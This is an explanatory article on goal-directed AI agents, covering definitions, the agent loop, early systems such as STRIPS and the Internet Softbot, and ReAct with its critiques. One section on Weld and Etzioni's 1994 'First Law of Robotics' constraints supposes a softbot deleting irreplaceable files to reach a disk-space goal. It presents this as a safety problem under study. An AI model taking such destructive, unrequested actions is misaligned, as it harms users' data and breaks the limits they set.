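# Goal-directed AI agents: how they work, the first attempts to build them, and what goes wrong when they act

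## What separates an agent from a text generator

A goal-directed AI agent is a computer system that takes an instruction from a user, carries out a series of actions to fulfil it, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The instruction might be to book a hotel room, repair software or collect research on a subject. Such programs have existed for decades, but most systems now called agents are built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An early commercial example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt describes the change from language models to agents as one from tools to actors.

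The contrast between a tool and an actor is useful, but both can contain exactly the same model.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of Portugal is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Lisbon". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A whole answer comes from repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the prompt is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the answer is a product with one factor per token:

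p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Somewhat confusingly, researchers often describe text generation in the vocabulary of agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the text so far a "state" and the next token an "action". The mathematics is sound, and it lets developers apply reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score) to language models. But such an action only adds a token to the text, which gives the model no new information about the outside world.

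*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual way of training a model on human preferences as a decision process with a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a whole reply, and the episode ends. Anything that happens afterwards happens because a person read the reply and acted on it. A chatbot often does harm through its users, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out, for example when they run malicious code it wrote for them, while an agent can also do harm directly, such as by breaking into a website.

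### The loop

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions over several steps based on what it observes. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as a web browser, a file system or a kitchen. An action is something the agent does to the environment, and an observation is the information the environment returns afterwards. The goal is the outcome the actions are meant to bring about. In agents built from language models, the goal is usually stated in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

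Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in *ReAct* (2022), give the standard formal version. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Everything it has seen and done up to that point makes up its context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), assigns a probability to each possible next action aₜ given the context cₜ. In the agent loop, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, both go into the context, and the policy runs again.

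The formula has no symbol for the goal, and papers represent it in different ways. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) makes it a separate input, g, which the policy depends on along with the observation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents, where each observation contains the task instruction along with the web page. In both cases, the model's input includes the goal whenever it picks an action.

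The environment has a state, sₜ, that the agent never sees in full. After an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent's next observation shows part of that state. This model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. For a hotel booking, the state includes which rooms are actually free, while the observation is a web page that may be out of date or leave out a detail the agent needs.

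An agent generates text inside a larger loop of actions and responses from its environment. The model still writes token by token, and one action usually takes many tokens. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The agent writes "go south", and the game does nothing until the command is complete. Then it returns a line such as "You are in front of a garden". A text generator working alone never gets this response from outside.

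### One request, handled twice

Suppose a user types: "Book me a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for Friday night, under €150."

A text generator that is asked to book a hotel room for Friday replies with advice. It tells the user to open a booking site, filter for free cancellation, set the price limit and check the cancellation deadline. It may name hotels from its training text. The advice may well be excellent, but the user still has no room, and the answer doesn't account for which hotels are full on Friday because the model never received that information.

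An agent with a web browser, given the same sentence, first observes the request and the booking site's search page (o₁). It searches with the city, the date, the price limit and the free-cancellation filter (a₁). The next observation, o₂, is a list of hotels with the Aurora at the top for €128. The agent opens the Aurora's page (a₂), and o₃ shows that the last room for Friday is gone.

The context now contains a fact that wasn't in the request, and the policy picks the next action given that fact. The agent opens the page of the next hotel on the list, the Cedro (a₃). The page (o₄) shows the same room at two prices, €131 with no refund and €146 with free cancellation. The agent selects the €146 rate (a₄), reaches the payment page (o₅) and submits the booking (a₅). The last observation, o₆, is a confirmation number. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt's actions and observations,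 in order.

The goal stayed the same when the plan changed halfway through. The requirement for a refundable room under €150 ruled out the cheaper rate at the Cedro, just as it would have at the Aurora. People call a system goal-directed when it behaves this way, although whether it really has a goal is a further question. The first four actions could be abandoned without consequences for anyone, while the fifth spends the user's money and takes a room off the market.

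The second system in this story can use the same model as the first. It adds a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that runs the loop. When the model writes something in an agreed format, such as search[Lisbon, Friday], the scaffold treats it as a tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the context. Without the scaffold, the model could write the same text, but no search would run. Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B in both ways, prompting it to answer questions directly in one condition and to look things up in Wikipedia in another, without changing its parameters.

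This is why *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models. The word "agent" refers to the model and its scaffold together, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is an agent before knowing what it is connected to. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers already runs a short version of the loop.

### Definitions that disagree

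The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything one can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators, such as a robot's motors, to affect them. This is the broadest definition in common use. The agent function maps every possible history of perceptions to an action. For example, a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The designer chooses a separate performance measure, which scores the states that the environment passes through. A *rational* agent takes whichever action it expects to score best, given what it has perceived and what it knew beforehand.

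This covers a great deal. Roli's lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, which follow the book, list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig remark that one could treat even a pocket calculator as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They mean the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

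Franklin and Graesser, in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), still wanted a line between agents and other programs. They reviewed about ten definitions then in use and objected that the textbook's excludes nothing, because every program is an agent if any input counts as "sensing" and any output as "acting". Their own definition also requires an agent to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later through its actions. A payroll program doesn't qualify because it prints the cheques and stops, and the cheques don't normally affect what it reads next month. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that monitors a person's typing and corrects it immediately might qualify.

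A language model that gives a single answer is much like the payroll program. A conversation is harder to classify, because each answer influences what the user types next, but the user does all the acting in between. The thermostat again counts as an agent, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it senses. Franklin and Graesser accept this as one of the risks of proposing a definition.

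For people who build agents from language models, the most useful distinction in practice is probably the one Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang draw in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which is based on who decides the order of the steps. In a *workflow*, a programmer fixes the order in code and the model carries out its part of each step, such as writing an outline, checking it, and then writing the document. In an *agent*, the model directs its own steps and use of tools.

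A workflow for the hotel request might search, take the top result, have the model fill in the guest's details, and submit the form. If the Aurora is full, the workflow fails unless the programmer wrote a branch for full hotels. Russell and Norvig describe similar behavior in the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway.

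Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and agents for tasks where nobody can say in advance how many steps are needed. Agents cost more to run, and an early mistake can compound in later steps, so developers commonly add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of turns. For many applications, Anthropic advises building neither and making one good call to a model instead.

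### Agency as a matter of degree

Other researchers have given up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between;
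- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or look far ahead.

Systems that help with a literature review can be more or less agentic. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the research itself. WebGPT, an early system that searched the web to answer questions, could do this to some extent.

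A thermostat scores high on some of these measures and low on others. It switches the heating without human intervention, and it behaves as if its objective were to keep the room at 20 degrees. But its maker specified exactly how it should do that, and it doesn't plan. Scoring it on each measure seems more informative than labelling it "agent" or "not an agent".

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) reaches a similar position by sorting the factors in existing definitions into three clusters. A system is more agentic when its environment and goals are more complex, when it takes instructions in natural language and needs less supervision, and when its design includes tools, planning or a control flow that the model directs. Model-directed control flow is also Anthropic's distinction, but here it is treated as a matter of degree.

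Here is how the definitions treat four systems. Where the authors do not discuss a case themselves, the verdict follows from their wording.

| | Thermostat | Single answer from a language model | Fixed booking workflow | Hotel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, *Intelligent Agents* | Agent | Agent, as trivially as the calculator | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Not an agent | Probably an agent | Agent |
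| Anthropic | Outside its scope (no language model) | Not an agent | "Agentic system", but not an agent | Agent |
| Chan and colleagues; Kapoor and colleagues | Little agency | Little agency | Some agency | More agency |

The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces it to Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995. Several more recent authors use the word "agenticness", which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes from Shavit and colleagues (2023) to describe agency as a spectrum.

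The main reason for the preference is that the underlying properties are matters of degree and vary independently. Three versions of the hotel agent illustrate this. The first finds the room at the Cedro and waits for the user to approve the payment. The second pays without asking. The third is told to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" and has to work out for itself that the trip requires a hotel. The second has a more direct impact than the first, while the third has a much less specific instruction and needs to plan more. All three could use the same model and loop, and it is hard to say at what point a non-agent would have become an agent.

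Even Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is blurry. In one of its workflows, a central model has a good deal of self-direction, because it breaks a task into subtasks that nobody has defined beforehand and hands them to other models.

Researchers who agree on a spectrum still disagree about what it measures. Chan and colleagues distinguish "autonomous" from "agentic", which many people would use interchangeably. They argue that factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator, have no agency because they affect only the product in front of them. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent must learn. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes learning and adaptation among its five components of an agent, whereas Franklin and Graesser treat learning as optional. If learning is required, much depends on what counts as learning. According to Schneider, in *Generative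 to Agentic AI* (2025), today's agents learn over the long term mostly by changing their own instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. A hotel-booking agent that kept no record from one booking to the next would rate poorly on learning but could still book a room.

*Defining AI Agents* argues that the lack of an accepted definition makes research on agents harder to reproduce. The lack of a definition also causes trouble for lawmakers, because a legal duty that applies to agents needs a threshold, and treating agency as a spectrum doesn't provide one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that no clear legal definition of agentic AI existed at the end of 2025. Singapore's governance framework offers a working definition, systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives "using AI agents", but this still leaves "AI agents" undefined.

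## Software agents before language models

An agent built on a language model uses the model to choose its next action. For decades, earlier agents usually chose theirs by planning. A programmer wrote down what each action required and what it would change, and a search program looked for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal.

### Planning with a hand-written model

The best-known early planner is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed it for the institute's robot, Shakey, a wheeled machine that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. They described the design in a technical note, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), before the program was finished, and then in a published paper, also cited as *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

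STRIPS stores the state of the world as a list of logical statements, such as "object B is at place b". For each action the robot can take, the programmer writes an operator with a name, a precondition, and two lists of effects. The delete list contains statements that stop being true, and the add list contains statements that become true.

In a small example from the technical note, the robot starts at a, object B at b, and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS compares the goal with the current list and looks for an operator that would reduce the difference. Pushing C away from c would do that, but the robot has to be at c to push it, so getting to c becomes a subgoal. STRIPS leaves C's destination open and turns to B. The robot has to be at b to push B, and pushing C to b would bring it there, so STRIPS chooses b as C's destination.

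| Action | Precondition | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(a, c) | robot at a | robot at a | robot at c |
| push(C, c, b) | C at c, robot at c | C at c, robot at c | C at b, robot at b |
| push(B, b, k) | B at b, robot at b | B at b, robot at b | B at k, robot at k |

The plan saves the robot a trip, but it pushes C to location b while B is still there. This works only if b has room for both, and the model doesn't include that information. Its rules prevent an object from being in two places at once but don't address whether two objects can share a place.

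Before STRIPS, a planner by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for everything an action left unchanged, for example that boxes stay put when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. In STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes handled it by assuming that whatever an operator's description doesn't mention stays the same. This makes the search far shorter, but if the programmer forgets to specify that a box can block a doorway, the planner will keep treating the doorway as clear. STRIPS builds its plan before the robot moves. Applying an operator only changes a list in the computer's memory, so the plan relies on predicted states, with no observations between steps.

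### The Internet Softbot

Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, at the University of Washington, applied planning to computers and networks, where a programmer can't write down the initial state. Their Internet Softbot ("software robot") worked through a Unix command line and the early web. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) explains it with the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University).

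The user fills in a form, and the software translates it into logic: for every file that is a memo, has "budget" as its subject and doesn't contain the word "draft", deliver it to this person. If the recipient is given only as Mitchell at CMU, the softbot has to find out which Mitchell the user means. Many AI programs of the time made a closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from their database as false, so a program with a single Mitchell on record would conclude that CMU had only one. The softbot instead runs the command finger mitchell@cmu.edu, which lists everyone there with that name, and asks the user to choose only if there are several. It also records that its list of CMU Mitchells is now complete. Without "at CMU", the search might cover the entire internet, so the softbot first estimates how much work a search would take and asks for more detail if it would take a lot.

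Next the softbot needs an address. The directory service netfind can supply one, but according to its description in the softbot's library, the softbot must already have the person's city or institution. To find the researcher David McAllester, the softbot would therefore search bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, read off his institution, and pass that to netfind. If a network gateway is down, it backtracks and tries another route. No programmer fixed the order of these steps, so the softbot is an agent even by Anthropic's stricter definition, written three decades later.

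Logical models replaced the thousand scripts, but somebody still had to write one for every service, stating how to call it and what the call would do. Etzioni and Weld present the models as an advantage, since adding a new service took only a new model and some search rules, and they were looking into ways of learning the models automatically. Writing them by hand was manageable for a few dozen Unix tools but not for the whole web.

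### Two constraints against harm

If a user told the softbot to reduce disk utilisation below 90%, it could delete irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without backing them up. A sound planner guarantees only that its plan will reach the goal, so this plan would count as correct. Weld and Etzioni (1994) raised this problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms" and named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

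One option was to give the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world. Weld and Etzioni worried that this would take too much computation, because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one. They preferred constraints, which let the agent accept any plan that reaches the goal without breaking them.

Their stronger constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th of n actions, and let θ fill in C's variables with particular things, such as a particular file. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

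if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

The agent must never break the condition C, even briefly, for anything that met it at the start, but it doesn't have to fix anything that already violated it. If C is that Gore's files are private and one was already readable when the agent began, the agent can leave that file as it is.

For the disk, C is "f is written to tape, or f is a file". A file called paper.tex with no backup satisfies C only because it exists, so deleting it would break the constraint. The planner tests for this whenever it considers adding an action. It can sometimes avoid a harmful effect by preventing the circumstance that the effect depends on, but deleting a file always removes it. The planner must therefore either drop the action or copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it. Copying it first frees the space without losing anything. If there were no tape and no other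 way to free the space, the softbot would have to refuse the request, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's orders.

This is too strict for many chores. To search old mail that the user keeps compressed, the softbot has to uncompress it for a while. So the weaker constraint, restore(C), looks only at the final world, Wₙ, and gives way to the goal G:

if Cθ is true in W₀, then either Cθ is true in Wₙ, or G requires Cθ to be false.

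With restore(compressed(f)), the softbot uncompresses the mail, searches it, and compresses it again. A user who explicitly asks for an uncompressed file still gets one. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up steps, abandoning any that it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni admit that by then the planner may already have picked an action that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none. They hadn't run into this problem in practice, which they attributed to most software actions being reversible. Compression is reversible, but the softbot can't undo sending confidential memos to the wrong Mitchell.

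More seriously, Weld and Etzioni assume in their definitions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. But the constraints were meant for the softbot, whose main achievement was working without complete information. Weld and Etzioni call relaxing these assumptions the most important open question, and they had not yet implemented the safety ideas when they described the softbot that year.

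The constraints also protect only what somebody thought to list. A person has to foresee the accident before writing a rule about unarchived files. Present-day agents have the same problem, because their instructions leave out most of what users would mind losing. Weld and Etzioni considered broader duties. An agent could be "thrifty" with valuable resources, but finding the thriftiest plan might again mean examining every plan. It could also be "vigilant" and stop people from harming themselves, though Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find this extremely annoying.

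### Learning from the user

Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, instead developed agents that learned from their users. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes, one for scheduling meetings and one for email. The assistant observed and imitated the user, took correction when it acted wrongly, and could also train on examples the user made up. If someone always filed messages from one sender in the same folder, the assistant could learn to file them. Maes and Kozierok argued that learning from the user took less work than engineering the knowledge by hand, and that people would accept an assistant more readily if it adapted to them.

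A new assistant's weakness is that it has no examples to learn from. Maes's group also worked on letting agents learn from one another. According to MIT News, an agent could use a bulletin board to ask other agents what they would do in the same situation. This helps with common tasks, but only if someone has done them before.

In a 1994 article that Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents* quote at length, Maes objected that the dominant style of interface, direct manipulation, made users start every task and monitor every event themselves. Ben Shneiderman had coined the term in 1982 for systems in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can undo it. He and Maes debated the matter in public in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

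Shneiderman based his case on control, predictability and, above all, responsibility. He argued that people can take responsibility for how they use a system if they can see what it will do. He also thought that agents would miss patterns. His group had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders on one screen, and odd lines in the plot turned out to be drug arrests, all made in one county on one day. He said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

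Maes replied that the web was too large, unstructured and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, and that its new users had no training. She argued that people delegate when they have too much to do, and said she wouldn't fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. One of her group's projects, Kasbah, let users send an agent to sell their belongings. A user could tell the agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and lower the price only near the end.

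Both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted software that adapts out of the user's sight, as in a car engine, so long as the user could still predict what the car would do. Maes thought they disagreed mainly because he was thinking of professional users with well-organised data, while she was thinking of amateurs on the web.

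An audience question about cockpits and medical systems probably brought out the more important difference. Maes answered that she had chosen tasks in which errors would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. A useless web page wastes a moment, and the Kasbah seller can lose at most $3 against the asking price. Her argument for delegation was strong for tasks like these, but much weaker for an agent that could delete files or spend money without a limit. Shneiderman said that operators who can't predict an automatic system switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

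Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about responsibility than the title suggests, since Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents. But Shneiderman later gave an example in which responsibility was harder to assign. At one of the debates, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the background poster and left nearly all of them unusable. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but also the colleague who used it and perhaps the manufacturer.

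### World of Bits

By the 2010s, researchers could train neural networks to act, including on the web. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks using low-level keyboard and mouse actions. These agents needed no softbot-style library, because the same clicks and keystrokes work on any website. ACT-1, a later agent built on a language model, also worked through a web browser.

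Training agents on the live web is difficult because pages change and the same action may not give the same result twice. Shi and colleagues had crowdworkers write tasks as questions in ordinary language and demonstrate how to answer them on real websites. Their platform saved the web traffic so that an agent could practise offline on an approximate copy of each site. The agents learned by behavioural cloning, in which a network is trained to reproduce the action a person took in the same situation, and by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success.

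The agents completed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, told an interviewer that the team named its computer-use part after the project, with the codename "World of Bits 2".

*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) explains why trial and error was so slow. In tasks such as booking a flight, reward is sparse and a single mistake can ruin the sequence. Suppose a booking takes ten actions and an untrained agent has a one in twenty chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. The common remedy was to start the agent off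 with human demonstrations.

In 2019, *Learning to Navigate the Web* reported a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits environments without using demonstrations. Its agent practiced on automatically generated instructions instead. It handled forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions, but these were variations on tasks that the researchers had set up in advance, with a reward for getting them right.

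The request for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon under €150 would have been hard for all of these systems. A softbot would need a logical model of the booking site, including what its payment button does and what counts as refundable. One of Maes's assistants would need to watch its user book similar rooms, or have access to another user's assistant that had already watched someone do so. An agent trained like those in World of Bits would need demonstrations or a lot of practice on suitable booking tasks, along with a reward for choosing the right room. None of them had general knowledge of hotels, refunds and cancellation deadlines, so people had to supply the relevant knowledge for each new kind of task.

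## The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

A language model learns much of this general knowledge from its training text. It can write that a refundable room usually costs more, or that knives tend to be in kitchen drawers, though nobody programmed in either fact. ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, lets a model use such knowledge while acting. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting", and the model does both in the same stream of text.

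Researchers had already tried reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It receives no new information along the way, so a fact it invents in an early step can carry through to the answer. Other systems, such as WebGPT, took actions without writing out their reasoning.

### Thoughts as actions

Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, and L the set of all possible pieces of text. ReAct enlarges the agent's set of actions to

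Â = A ∪ L

An action âₜ taken from L is a *thought*. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The policy then chooses the next action based on a context that includes the thought. This helps when the right action is hard to infer directly from the history so far, because the model can work out part of the problem in text and then use the result. The model might use a thought to break the goal into parts, pick out the one useful line in a long observation, record what is already done, or change the plan after a failure.

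L, the set of possible texts, is unlimited, so an agent that began with no knowledge of language could hardly learn by trial and error which texts help. A trained language model already gives sensible text a high probability. Yao and colleagues therefore kept PaLM-540B's parameters unchanged and put between one and six worked examples in its prompt. A person made each example by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions.

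One of these examples concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation of the area that its eastern part extends into. The agent has three commands. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or similar titles if there is no such article. "Lookup" finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. A shortened version of the trajectory follows.

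| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | A definition that doesn't mention an eastern sector |
| Look for the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find how high the High Plains are | search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
| Try the American one | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
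| This answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | End of the task |

The agent gets the name "High Plains", which isn't in the question, from its second observation and searches for it in the third step. The Internet Softbot found David McAllester's address in much the same way, but somebody had to write a logical model of each service it used. Here the scaffold only has to recognise three commands, and the language model works out from the examples what they are for.

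### Results with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require at least two Wikipedia passages to answer, and Fever, a set of claims that the model has to label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. The baselines used the same worked examples with the thoughts, the actions or both removed.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
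|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back to sampled reasoning | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Sampled reasoning, falling back to ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory, perhaps partly because its search tool was deliberately weak. Looking things up helped more on Fever, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a small detail. Combining search with the model's memory worked better than using either alone. In one version, ReAct tried first, and if it had no answer after a set number of steps, the model wrote 21 separate chains of reasoning and took the most common answer. Systems trained specifically for these tests were still far ahead, scoring 67.5 on HotpotQA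 and 89.5 on Fever.

The gains were larger on tasks that needed many actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household tasks, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 new games, compared with 45% for the best acting-only prompt and 37% for BUTLER, an agent that had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each kind of task. Even the worst ReAct prompt reached 48%. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting alone and 59.6% for human experts.

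The thoughts may have helped the ReAct agent in the knife game. The acting-only agent picked up a knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same few commands until the attempt ended. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it now had to go to the sink, and then went there.

Yao and colleagues also tried a version whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal. It completed 53% of games at best. In the knife game it wrote that it needed "a clean knife", took one it hadn't washed, put it on the counter, and kept trying to put it there again.

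### How ReAct failed

Yao and colleagues studied where ReAct and reasoning alone went wrong on HotpotQA. They read 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method, 200 in total, and labelled the failures by hand.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
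| Reasonable answer that didn't match the official wording | 29% | 28% |

Once the model could look things up, it almost never invented facts, but it more often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the model always chose the most probable next token. That is plausible, since a failed action adds little to the context except another example of that action, which makes the model likely to generate it again.

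The percentages come from only 50 failures per method. A correct answer could also rest on bad reasoning. Asked which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first, a ReAct agent read about a district of Venice and a 2013 film, and concluded that San Marco was older. This counted as correct. The researchers found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of ReAct's successes and 14% of the successes from reasoning alone.

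### Do the thoughts do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct succeeded on ALFWorld mostly because the model copied a pattern from its prompt, rather than because it reasoned between actions. In the original experiments, the two worked examples in the prompt always showed the same kind of task as the test. For instance, an agent that had to heat something had just read two examples of heating something.

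They tested this by changing the examples but not the game. First they moved all the thoughts into one passage at the start, reworded to make sense in advance ("once I find the object, next I need to take it"). Then they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an encouraging sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also swapped 36 names for synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", and tried examples of a different household task. Their later version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added an acting-only baseline and WebShop. These are the success rates it reports on ALFWorld, in per cent.

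| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

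The most damaging result is in the last row, where every model failed almost every task when neither example matched, even though these household tasks share up to 80% of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

But similarity can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone with PaLM, because both prompts used the same trajectories and differed only in the thoughts. The stronger evidence against including thoughts is that this advantage didn't carry over reliably to newer models. GPT-4 did far better without them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without them, by a smaller margin.

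Moving the thoughts to the start tests whether they have to alternate with actions, which is a narrower question than whether reasoning helps. Three of the four models scored higher with all the thoughts at the start than with none, although the difference for Claude Opus is small for a sample of 60 games. Putting the thoughts first also depends on ALFWorld being a house where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, as Bhambri and colleagues note. By contrast, an agent that finds the Aurora's last room gone has something new to reason about halfway through its task.

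Evidence is mixed on whether the content of a thought matters. Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo, while GPT-4 improved. For GPT-3.5-Instruct, 40% of the actions that directly followed a thought were invalid. Some thoughts were unhelpful. One agent that had to put a pencil on a shelf found the first shelf empty and wrote that it needed another. In the original experiments, a shopping agent looking for a sixteen-pack of banana chips wrote that the six-pack seemed good to buy, but then correctly clicked on the sixteen-pack. But Yao and colleagues got an agent to succeed at an ALFWorld game it had been failing by deleting an invented sentence from one thought and adding hints to another, so the text can steer what follows.

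Some of the low scores are probably due more to formatting than to planning. GPT-4o completed no ALFWorld games under any of the prompts, because it put explanations before its commands and the scaffold couldn't parse them. On WebShop, no model scored above 8% with any prompt, which is too low to draw much from the differences. The critique didn't retest HotpotQA or Fever. It also didn't test the basic loop of acting and observing, since the agents used it in every condition, including the one without thoughts.

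### Reasoning in current agents

Developers of current agents mostly train the model to reason before a tool call, read the result, and reason again before the next call, instead of using worked examples to produce this behaviour. The user supplies a task, and the scaffold supplies a description of the available tools.

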